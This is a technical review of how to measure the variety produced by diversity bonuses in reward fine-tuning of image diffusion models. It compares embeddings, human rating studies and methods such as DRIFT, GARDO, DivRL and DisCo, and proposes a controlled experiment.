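Ma and colleagues measured the diversity of seven versions of FLUX.1-dev, including the untuned one, with DINOv2 distances and with a test for near-duplicates in VAE latents. On the object task, the two measures ranked all seven in the same order. On the other two tasks, they disagreed only about the place of GARDO, which trains on DINOv3 distances. DINOv2 features are more similar to the ones GARDO trains on, but they did not always favor it. DINOv2 ranked GARDO second for text rendering and the latents ranked it fourth, but with PickScore as the reward, GARDO did slightly better on the latents.

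### Agreement with human judgments of variety

The most direct human test so far seems to come from Google DeepMind. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) first checked whether people can judge the variety of a set of images. They controlled what varied within each set, such as the material of a chair or only the kind of object, and asked expert raters which of two sets was more diverse.

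| Question put to the raters | Intended answer, sets of 4 | Intended answer, sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which set is more diverse in a named aspect? | 82.5% | 53.3% |

The raters could also answer that the sets were equal or that they couldn't tell, so the result in the first row is no better than guessing. For sets of eight, asking raters to first count the different values of the aspect raised the match to 77.9%. People evidently need to know which kind of variety to look for, so there may be no general human sense of variety for an embedding to match.

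The main study covered 86 concept-aspect pairs, such as apples and colour. A language model proposed the pairs and the researchers checked them. Five generators made 20 pictures per prompt, which the team combined at random into sets of eight. Five raters judged each comparison between two generators, and their agreement was above 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Including the pilot runs, the study collected 24,591 judgments from 20 people.

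Albuquerque and colleagues then computed a Vendi score for each set with several embeddings and checked whether the set that the raters preferred had the higher score. They left out ties, so guessing would be right half the time. The embeddings came from Inception, ViT (a larger ImageNet classifier), DINOv2, CLIP, and PaLI, which processes images and text together.

All the networks agreed with the raters in roughly 65% of comparisons, with no significant differences between networks. Agreement rose to about 80% in the roughly one quarter of comparisons where the raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four, and the three image-only networks (Inception, DINOv2 and ViT) did best there. These figures imply agreement of only about 60% on the remaining comparisons.

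On the controlled sets, ViT did best and Inception did poorly. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that Inception features detect near-identical pictures well but fail when something irrelevant varies, such as the background behind an unchanging animal. Naming the aspect for CLIP and PaLI gave no significant advantage, even though the raters had needed it.

The scores were more reliable for whole generators than for single sets. Humans rated Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 highest overall, and none of the embedding rankings that the researchers compared in detail reversed a significant human result. Training also averages over many groups, which reduces random errors. But if an embedding consistently gives more weight to backgrounds than to poses, averaging won't correct that bias.

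The raters judged one aspect, while an image-only embedding also reflects everything else in the picture, so part of the disagreement between them is not due to poor features. The main comparison doesn't include DreamSim or DINOv3, the encoders used in DRIFT and GARDO, so it doesn't show which of the two to use.

### Measuring one named aspect

If people need to be told which aspect of the pictures to compare, a similarity measure could take that aspect as an input too. Khanuja and colleagues evaluate their prompt-writing system with TPIPS, a similarity measure that takes a short text such as "lighting" or "pose" along with the pictures. Its developers trained it on human similarity judgments. TPIPS should place the terrier and the poodle close together when the text is "pose", and the brown and black terriers far apart when it is "colour". Khanuja and colleagues also report Vendi scores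 from DINOv2 and DreamSim, but treat them as measures of overall spread.

A user asking for pictures can name the aspect in which the pictures should differ. In general training, the developer would have to choose an aspect for every prompt, which is part of the work that a generic distance avoids.

### Separating structure from identity

*DivRL*, the method for generating new pictures of a particular subject, computes two scores that distinguish the four dog variants. Both scores use features from inside a pretrained diffusion model. Some of these features are semantic and indicate which part of an object, such as an ear, lies at a given point, while the others are visual and describe how that part looks.

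To compute the identity score, Wang and colleagues match each point in one picture to the most semantically similar point in the other. They keep the matches with a semantic similarity above 0.7, then calculate the share whose visual similarity is also above 0.7. Position doesn't matter, so a mirrored ear still matches the original, but a black ear or a poodle's ear should not.

The structural score compares patches within each picture before it compares the pictures. If $F$ holds the visual features of all patches, each scaled to length 1, then

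$$M = FF^\top, \qquad S = 1 - \text{corr}(M_{\text{ref}}, M_{\text{gen}})$$

Each entry of $M$ is the similarity between two patches of the same picture, and the correlation runs over all entries of the two matrices.

For example, suppose the original is a strip of four patches that show, from left to right, body, body, head and grass, and that similarity is 1 between patches of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Off the diagonal, $M$ then has ones only in the entries that compare the first and second patches. The black terrier and the poodle have the same matrix, because their two body patches still match each other, so both get a structural score of 0. In the mirror image, the third and fourth patches match instead, so the correlation falls to 0.47 and the score rises to 0.53.

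| Variant | Same identity? | Same structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Black fur | no | yes |
| Mirror image | yes | no |
| From above | yes | no |
| Poodle, same pose | no | yes |

Real features separate the two less cleanly. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the structural score rises moderately when an unchanged subject appears in a new scene, more when the pose changes, and most when both change. They acknowledge that the score mainly measures pose and viewpoint and may miss other changes in composition or meaning.

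Wang and colleagues average the original 48 × 48 grid down to 24 × 24 during training because the finer grid led to texture artefacts. This also cuts the number of entries in $M$ from 5.3 million to about 332,000.

*DivRL* compares each generated picture with a reference photograph. Its formula works for any two pictures, so a developer could average it over sibling pictures to get a set-level bonus for new poses. However, a mirror image would still earn a high score.

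### Comparing faces in scenes with several people

A whole-image embedding of a crowd mixes information about faces with information about clothes and scenery. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DisCo, a method meant to stop generators from giving several people the same face. DisCo detects and crops each face, then embeds it with ArcFace, a face-recognition network. ArcFace is trained to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people further apart, so lighting and expression should have little effect on the distance.

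DisCo uses the face embeddings in two rewards:

$$r_{\text{image}} = 1 - \max_{j \neq k} s(f_j, f_k), \qquad r_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5(S - S_{-i})}}$$

The first depends on the cosine similarity $s$ of the two most similar faces in one picture. In the second, $S$ is the average similarity between all faces in the group, and $S_{-i}$ is the same average without the faces in picture $i$. The difference $S_{-i} - S$ is how much picture $i$ adds to the mean pairwise distance, and the formula maps it to a number between 0 and 1.

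In a group of 21 pictures, the usual size in DisCo, this second reward, the group reward, varies little. Suppose each picture has four faces, and any two faces have a similarity of 0.5, except that the faces in one picture resemble no other face. That picture gets a group reward of 0.56 and the others get just under 0.50. A separate reward for drawing the right number of people is either 0 or 1, so the relative weights of these rewards matter a lot.

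Borse and colleagues added the parts one at a time to the generator Krea-Dev. "Unique faces" is the share of pictures without a repeated face. "Identity spread" is the number of distinct people across the whole test set, relative to the number requested. The curriculum starts training mostly with scenes of two to four people and gradually adds scenes of up to seven.

| Rewards and training | Correct count (%) | Unique faces (%) | Identity spread (%) |
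|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 73.6 | 45.8 | 50.6 |
| Faces within a picture | 66.2 | 78.6 | 50.8 |
| Also faces across the group | 67.3 | 80.2 | 72.5 |
| Also the number of people | 81.1 | 83.2 | 68.3 |
| Also human preference | 79.2 | 82.6 | 73.7 |
| Also the curriculum | 83.5 | 89.7 | 90.6 |

Comparing faces only within each picture removed many duplicates there but hardly changed the number of distinct people overall, because the same faces reappeared in other pictures. The group reward used the same face features and raised identity spread by 22 points, so a good embedding is not enough if the reward doesn't compare faces across pictures. The curriculum added another 17 points.

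The full method worked even better on FLUX.1-dev, where unique faces rose from 48.2% to 98.6% and identity spread from 50.5% to 98.3%. But these rewards apply only to pictures with detectable human faces, and they don't directly encourage new arrangements of the group.

### No clean test of the embedding in training

No published run seems to vary only the embedding used in a diversity bonus. DRIFT and GARDO use different encoders, but they also differ in their distance formulas and in how the distance affects the advantages. Comparing their results therefore doesn't show which encoder is better.

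The closest experiment is a second version of *DivRL*, in which Wang and colleagues replaced the diffusion features with DINOv2 features. They kept the training settings the same but also had to replace the identity score. The table shows both structural measures for each model.

| Features used in training | Structural score, diffusion features | Structural score, DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|
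| Untuned model | 0.659 | 0.433 |
| Diffusion features | 0.689 | 0.453 |
| DINOv2 features | 0.698 | 0.455 |

The two tuned models are almost equally varied by either measure. This suggests that the self-similarity formula matters more than the network it uses, but it is weak evidence about ordinary distances between whole-image embeddings.

Borse and colleagues also replaced DisCo's face comparison with a CLIP-based comparison of clothing, and the clothing became more varied. This shows that a developer can redirect a bonus by changing the features it compares, though the two versions had different goals. Training with the face comparison alone also increased variety in clothing and body type, as judged by a separate vision-language model.

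### Scale, unfamiliar pictures and cost

Switching embeddings usually means retuning the bonus. Images that the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates from the same prompt have an average squared distance of 0.748 in DreamSim and 0.268 in CLIP. Replacing DreamSim with CLIP in a plain sum of quality and distance would therefore shrink the bonus to about a third of its size. Dividing each distance by the untuned model's average in the same embedding would correct this.

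DRIFT's separate normalisation removes such differences in scale, but the effect of its cap on large distances still depends on the encoder. A cap of 1 would almost never take effect with CLIP. In GARDO, He and colleagues multiply positive advantages by distances, so the embedding affects the strength of training. Halving all the distances halves every positive advantage and leaves the negative ones unchanged.

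The length of the embeddings can also distort distances. Two vectors that point in the same direction but have lengths of 10 and 12 have a cosine distance of 0 and a squared distance of 4. Scaling all embeddings to length 1 removes this difference.

Distances are least reliable for pictures unlike those in the encoder's training data, such as the smears that DRIFT's cap guards against. DisCo can fail differently, because its detector discards faces below a confidence of 0.7 and a badly distorted face may therefore drop out of the comparison. A picture with fewer than two detected faces gets an image reward of 0.5, more than a picture of two clear faces with a similarity of 0.7 would get.

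Embedding the pictures adds little computation. DreamSim normally runs three networks of about 86 million weights each, once per picture, whereas Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has about 2.5 billion weights and runs ten times for each training picture. VAE latents need no extra computation because the generator already produces them, but *DivRL*'s original features require running a diffusion network on each finished picture. DisCo may have to embed 147 faces for a group of 21 pictures with seven people each, but comparing all 10,731 pairs of faces takes only one dot product of short vectors per pair.

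## Whether the added variety is compositional or superficial

A diversity score can rise because of differences in subject, pose, layout or viewpoint, which are compositional, or differences in colour, texture or noise that leave the arrangement unchanged, which are superficial. For example, a model's elephants might face different ways, or the same elephant might appear under skies of different colours. Most diversity bonuses reward both kinds of variety, but superficial variety is of little use to an art director who wants ten different ideas.

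### The cheapest variety comes first

Training favours whatever variety costs the least reward. Suppose again that front views score 1.0 and side views 0.9, and that each picture can have warm or cool colours, which the scorer rates equally. A difference in view adds 0.5 to the distance between two pictures, and so does a difference in colour. If $w$ is the share of front views and $v$ the share of warm pictures, a bonus of weight $L$ on the mean distance gives

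$$J = 0.9 + 0.1w + L\,w(1-w) + L\,v(1-v)$$

For any positive weight $L$, the best mix of colours is an even split, but side views become worth drawing only when $L$ exceeds 0.1. At $L = 0.08$, the optimal model draws the same front view in two colour schemes, and its mean distance is 0.25, half the possible maximum. A bonus with a small weight can thus produce a respectable diversity score without restoring any lost viewpoints. New backgrounds behind the same pose also add diversity with little loss of reward, as long as the scorer doesn't penalize them.

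Smeared or noisy pictures can also increase the diversity bonus, so DRIFT caps its distances. The cap of 1 is a third above the average squared distance for the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a smeared picture can still receive a larger bonus than a typical good one. But defects raise diversity only if they differ from picture to picture. When He and colleagues trained a model on text rendering without a penalty, its pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds, and its diversity still fell.

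Training can exploit even a score designed to measure structure, such as the one in *DivRL*. Wang and colleagues found texture artefacts when they used a finer grid of patches, and they suspect that the model was raising the score by changing texture instead of structure.

Their tests of the gate's settings point to a subtler problem. The table lists the structural score alongside outline overlap, which they did not use in training and measured after scaling both outlines to the same size.

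| Training | Structural score (higher is more varied) | Overlap of outlines (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.659 | 0.694 |
| Structure only | 0.704 | 0.634 |
| Gate with threshold 0.4 | 0.713 | 0.652 |
| Gate with a penalty ten times weaker than usual | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| Gate with a penalty ten times heavier than usual | 0.689 | 0.716 |

The model with the highest structural score produced outlines closer to the photograph's than the untuned model did. The structural score may have picked up real changes that the outline overlap missed, such as a dog turning its head towards the camera. But by the trained score alone, the weak-penalty model would have seemed the most varied of the five.

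### Clusters in a collapsed group

The cluster bonus can reward trivial differences, because k-means with a fixed number of clusters splits even a nearly collapsed group. Suppose 24 front views differ only slightly in shade, and k-means splits them into clusters of 10, 8, 5 and 1. If their quality scores are equal, the picture alone in its cluster gets an advantage of +4.48, and each picture in the largest cluster gets −0.50. The advantages would be the same if the lone picture were a side view.

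How often this happens depends on the number of clusters. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues divide the pictures into $k$ clusters, but the main text gives neither a value for $k$ nor a rule for choosing it. It also omits the width of the Gaussian kernel, so a reader cannot work out how small a difference was enough to earn the bonus.

The printed formula adds to the uncertainty because it uses the eigenvectors of $D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$ with the smallest eigenvalues, where $A$ is the similarity matrix and $D$ holds its row sums. Standard spectral clustering uses those with the largest eigenvalues, which capture the main groupings. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues would mostly reflect noise. This is probably a notation error, since the clustering did single out the rare side view of an elephant.

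A developer could instead merge all pictures that lie within a fixed distance of one another. A collapsed group would then form one cluster, every picture in it would get the same bonus, and GRPO would cancel that bonus. But this means the bonus would not help a model that has already collapsed. DRIFT's separate normalisation also magnifies trivial differences, whereas GARDO's multiplier shrinks with the raw distance.

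### DRIFT on trained and untrained measures

If the model only learned to exploit the encoder used to compute the bonus, diversity should rise in that encoder's features and hardly anywhere else. The DRIFT experiments partly test this, because DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances and Liu and colleagues also report CLIP distances, recall (here, how much of the untuned model's range the tuned model still covers) and the Vendi score. The table gives DRIFT's average gain over the other fine-tuning methods.

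| Generator and reward | DreamSim (used in training) | CLIP | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | +36% | +25% | +17% | +9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | +27% | +23% | +9% | +4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | +15% | +14% | +81% | +11% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | +11% | +10% | +19% | +17% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gains shrink from left to right, as they would if training had partly exploited DreamSim. On the newer generator, the order is different and recall improves the most. The 81% gain is small in absolute terms, because recall was 0.17 for DRIFT and between 0.07 and 0.14 for the competing methods.

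Some competitors were also closer to DRIFT in individual comparisons than on average. With PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT beat the KL-penalised model by 37% in DreamSim diversity and 30% in CLIP diversity, but by only 1% in recall and 3% in Vendi score. With HPSv2 on the same generator, DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi score than DRIFT, 48.7 against 45.9.

Percentage gains are hard to compare across measures with different ranges. A fairer comparison takes the diversity that plain GRPO loses on each measure and asks how much of that loss DRIFT prevents:

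| Generator and reward | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 52% | 20% | 12% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 46% | 21% | 12% | 13% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 34% | 23% | 11% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 23% | 24% | 2% | 13% |

On this scale, DreamSim scores clearly highest in three of the four settings and ties with CLIP in the fourth. The recall figures are somewhat too low because the untuned model scores 1.0 by being compared with its own pictures, while a fresh batch from the same model would score lower. Even so, DRIFT seems to preserve more of the variety that DreamSim measures than of the variety that the other metrics measure.

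The gap between DreamSim and CLIP could also have a benign explanation. CLIP features are probably less sensitive to viewpoint than DreamSim features, so DreamSim would show a larger gain if DRIFT mainly preserved variety in viewpoint. CLIP is not an independent check on DreamSim, because DreamSim's embedding includes CLIP features, and pushing images apart in DreamSim tends to push them apart in CLIP.

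The evaluation used 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts. A set of 40 pictures cannot have a Vendi score above 40, but the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 79, so the calculation must have pooled pictures from different prompts. The score therefore also reflects how much pictures of different animals differ from each other. The paper doesn't name the network used to compute the Vendi score or recall, so it is unclear how independent these measures are of DreamSim.

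Results on larger prompt sets are more favourable to DRIFT. With 100 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 200 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CLIP diversity rose more on average than DreamSim diversity in all four settings. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2, for example, the gains were 29% in CLIP diversity and 19% in DreamSim diversity. If training had merely exploited a quirk in DreamSim, the CLIP gains should have been smaller than the DreamSim gains.

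DRIFT's reported reward advantage of 14% to 56% at equal diversity may be too high. Liu and colleagues matched checkpoints by DreamSim diversity, which is also the measure DRIFT trains on. If DRIFT's pictures are less varied than their DreamSim score suggests, its advantage at equal actual variety would be smaller.

None of these measures distinguishes a new pose from a new background, so the paper relies on pictures for that. Liu and colleagues state that the added variety reflects "genuine structural and compositional variation" and goes beyond texture and colour. In their examples, the baselines repeat breeds, poses and backgrounds, while DRIFT varies them. But the examples are selections, such as ten rats from each version of the method, and readers cannot tell how typical they are. The paper includes no study with human participants.

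### GARDO and DiverseGRPO

On the object task, GARDO scored higher on diversity than the untuned model, but He and colleagues computed the score with DINOv3, which also supplies the distances used in training. A weakness in DINOv3's features would affect both the score and those distances.

In tests by Ma and colleagues, GARDO's images for the object task were also more varied than the untuned model's when measured in the generator's own latents, which its bonus does not use. The gain is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of DINOv3, but this measure cannot distinguish new poses from new colours.

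GARDO doesn't always produce more diversity than the untuned model, even when its own encoder is used to measure diversity. He et al. also combined GARDO with DiffusionNFT, a training method that adjusts the predicted velocity directly and doesn't need step probabilities. This combination had a diversity score of 14.57, compared with 11.78 without GARDO and 13.87 with an ordinary KL penalty, all far below the untuned model's 21.84.

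DiverseGRPO's main diversity measure is again DreamSim, which was also used in training. Liu and colleagues add three measures that compare the tuned model's pictures with the untuned model's. With PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FID improved from 56.2 to 43.1 and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares pictures region by region, from 0.170 to 0.214. BeyondFID, a related measure of how well one collection covers another, rose from 0.067 to 0.190.

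FID uses Inception features, so these results do not depend on DreamSim alone. But they show that the tuned model stayed closer to the untuned one, which is what the constraint on the first denoising steps is designed to achieve. The early steps fix the layout, so some of the preserved variety is probably compositional, but the constraint may have contributed more to it than the bonus did. The evidence on pose and viewpoint again comes from inspecting images. For a prompt about a cute young woman, the baseline repeated nearly the same expression and viewpoint, while DiverseGRPO did not.

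The main results for the three methods include neither human ratings of variety nor counts of poses, layouts or viewpoints. Such counts are possible, since Borse and colleagues counted distinct people and Onoda and colleagues counted categories of perceived race, but both groups counted the attribute that their reward targeted. A count is more informative for a general-purpose bonus, because the bonus does not specify what will vary.

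### DivGenBench and varied instructions

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a benchmark that measures identity, style, layout and tone separately. DivGenBench has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of these four dimensions, and every prompt names the attributes it wants:

| Dimension | What the prompts specify | Score |
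|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and one of 40 physical features | Average similarity between all generated faces |
| Style | One of 27 styles of painting | How much of a collection of real paintings the pictures cover |
| Layout | Two to five objects of one of 80 kinds | How differently the objects sit in pictures of one prompt |
| Tone | One of 18 keywords for saturation, contrast or brightness | Spread of saturation, contrast and brightness |

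Chen and colleagues used it to test their method, D²-Align, alongside three others on FLUX.1-dev. D²-Align first learns a correction to the scorer, which tends to overrate glossy pictures, and then trains the generator on the corrected score. It has no diversity bonus. The last column gives the score from HPS-v2.1, the scorer used in training.

| Model | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style | Layout | Tone | HPS-v2.1 |
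|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

Both GRPO methods became less varied on every dimension. Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of its coverage of painting styles and almost a third of its layout score. The collapse after ordinary reward fine-tuning therefore affects composition as well as colour and style. The comparison with D²-Align is less clear, because D²-Align gained only a little more than half as much HPS-v2.1 reward as Flow-GRPO, and an earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint would also have been more varied.

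Three of the four scores mainly test whether a model follows varied instructions. A model could do well on identity by drawing the same elderly woman for every seed of one prompt and the same young man for every seed of another, but it would be useless to someone who typed "a portrait" and wanted ideas. Consistent with this reading, Flow-GRPO improved on all four dimensions when Chen and colleagues added a reward for matching the prompt, with style coverage rising from 0.044 to 0.133, although the reward did not explicitly target variety.

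The layout score is the exception, since it compares pictures of the same prompt. A detector draws a box around each object. For two pictures with $n_1$ and $n_2$ objects, the program pairs up the boxes as well as it can and computes

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{\max(n_1, n_2)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{combined area}}$$

The layout score, which is 1 minus the average similarity, could measure how a diversity bonus affects composition, but it has two limitations. A boat seen from the front and a boat seen from the side count as identical if they fill the same box. The score also counts it as variety when a picture has the wrong number of objects. If one picture shows the three boats the prompt asked for and another shows two of them in the same places, their similarity is 2/3, so the missing boat adds 1/3 to the score for that pair.

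Chen and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge 80 sets of pictures and choose which of five models best reflected the requested diversity without repetition. An even split would give each model 20% of the votes. On tone, D²-Align got 33.7%, the untuned model 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. On style, D²-Align got 37.3%, the untuned model 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. People evidently notice the collapse, but the question combined following instructions with avoiding repetition, and none of the models had been trained with a diversity bonus.

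### A test that would decide the matter

A convincing test would train one generator on one reward in six ways: with plain GRPO, with a well-tuned KL penalty, with each of the three bonuses, and with a placebo. The placebo would be a real bonus whose values are shuffled among the pictures in each group, so it would add as much noise to training but no information about which pictures differ. Several runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance.

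The comparison should use checkpoints with equal reward, at two or more reward levels. Exact matches are rarely available, so Liu and colleagues chose DRIFT checkpoints with slightly higher reward than the baseline, which is a good rule because it makes the measured gain in diversity a conservative estimate. A quality score not used in training should also be about equal, or smears could be counted as variety.

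Each model would then generate, say, 12 pictures for each of 100 ordinary prompts that don't specify pose or viewpoint. Three kinds of measurement would follow.

Variety should be measured with an encoder that shares no component with those used in training, which rules out CLIP and the DINO family for these three bonuses. Repeating the measurement on greyscale copies with the background removed would show how much of the gain comes from colour and scenery. Comparing each image with both another image and its mirror image, and using the smaller distance, would prevent flipped copies from counting as variety.

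Annotators would record the viewpoint, the camera distance, and the subject's pose and position in the frame. The variety in each attribute can then be expressed as an effective number of categories, an easily interpreted measure from ecology that underlies the Vendi score. A model that produces 95% front views and 5% side views has 1.22 effective viewpoints, and one with a 75–25 split has 1.75.

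In a blind sorting test, people who don't know which model made a set of pictures would sort them into piles, once by arrangement and once by colour and lighting. The instructions have to name the aspect to sort by, because raters in the Google DeepMind study did no better than chance when asked only which set was more diverse.

The three explanations for a higher diversity score predict different patterns:

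| Measurement | New poses and viewpoints | New colours and backgrounds | Noise and smears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in a held-out embedding | rises | rises | rises |
| The same, greyscale and without background | rises | hardly changes | rises |
| Effective number of viewpoints and poses | rises | no change | no change |
| Piles sorted by arrangement | rises | no change | unreliable |
| Outside quality score | no change | no change | falls |

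Recoloured and mirrored copies of images from a model trained with plain GRPO would make a useful control. If a diversity measure rises as much for these copies as for images from a bonus-trained model, it cannot support a claim that the bonus made composition more varied.

The human sorting is feasible. Six models at two reward levels and 100 prompts give 1,200 sets, and if three people each sort every set in two ways, that makes 7,200 sorts. Each sort takes longer than a simple comparison, but the Google DeepMind study collected more than three times as many judgments.
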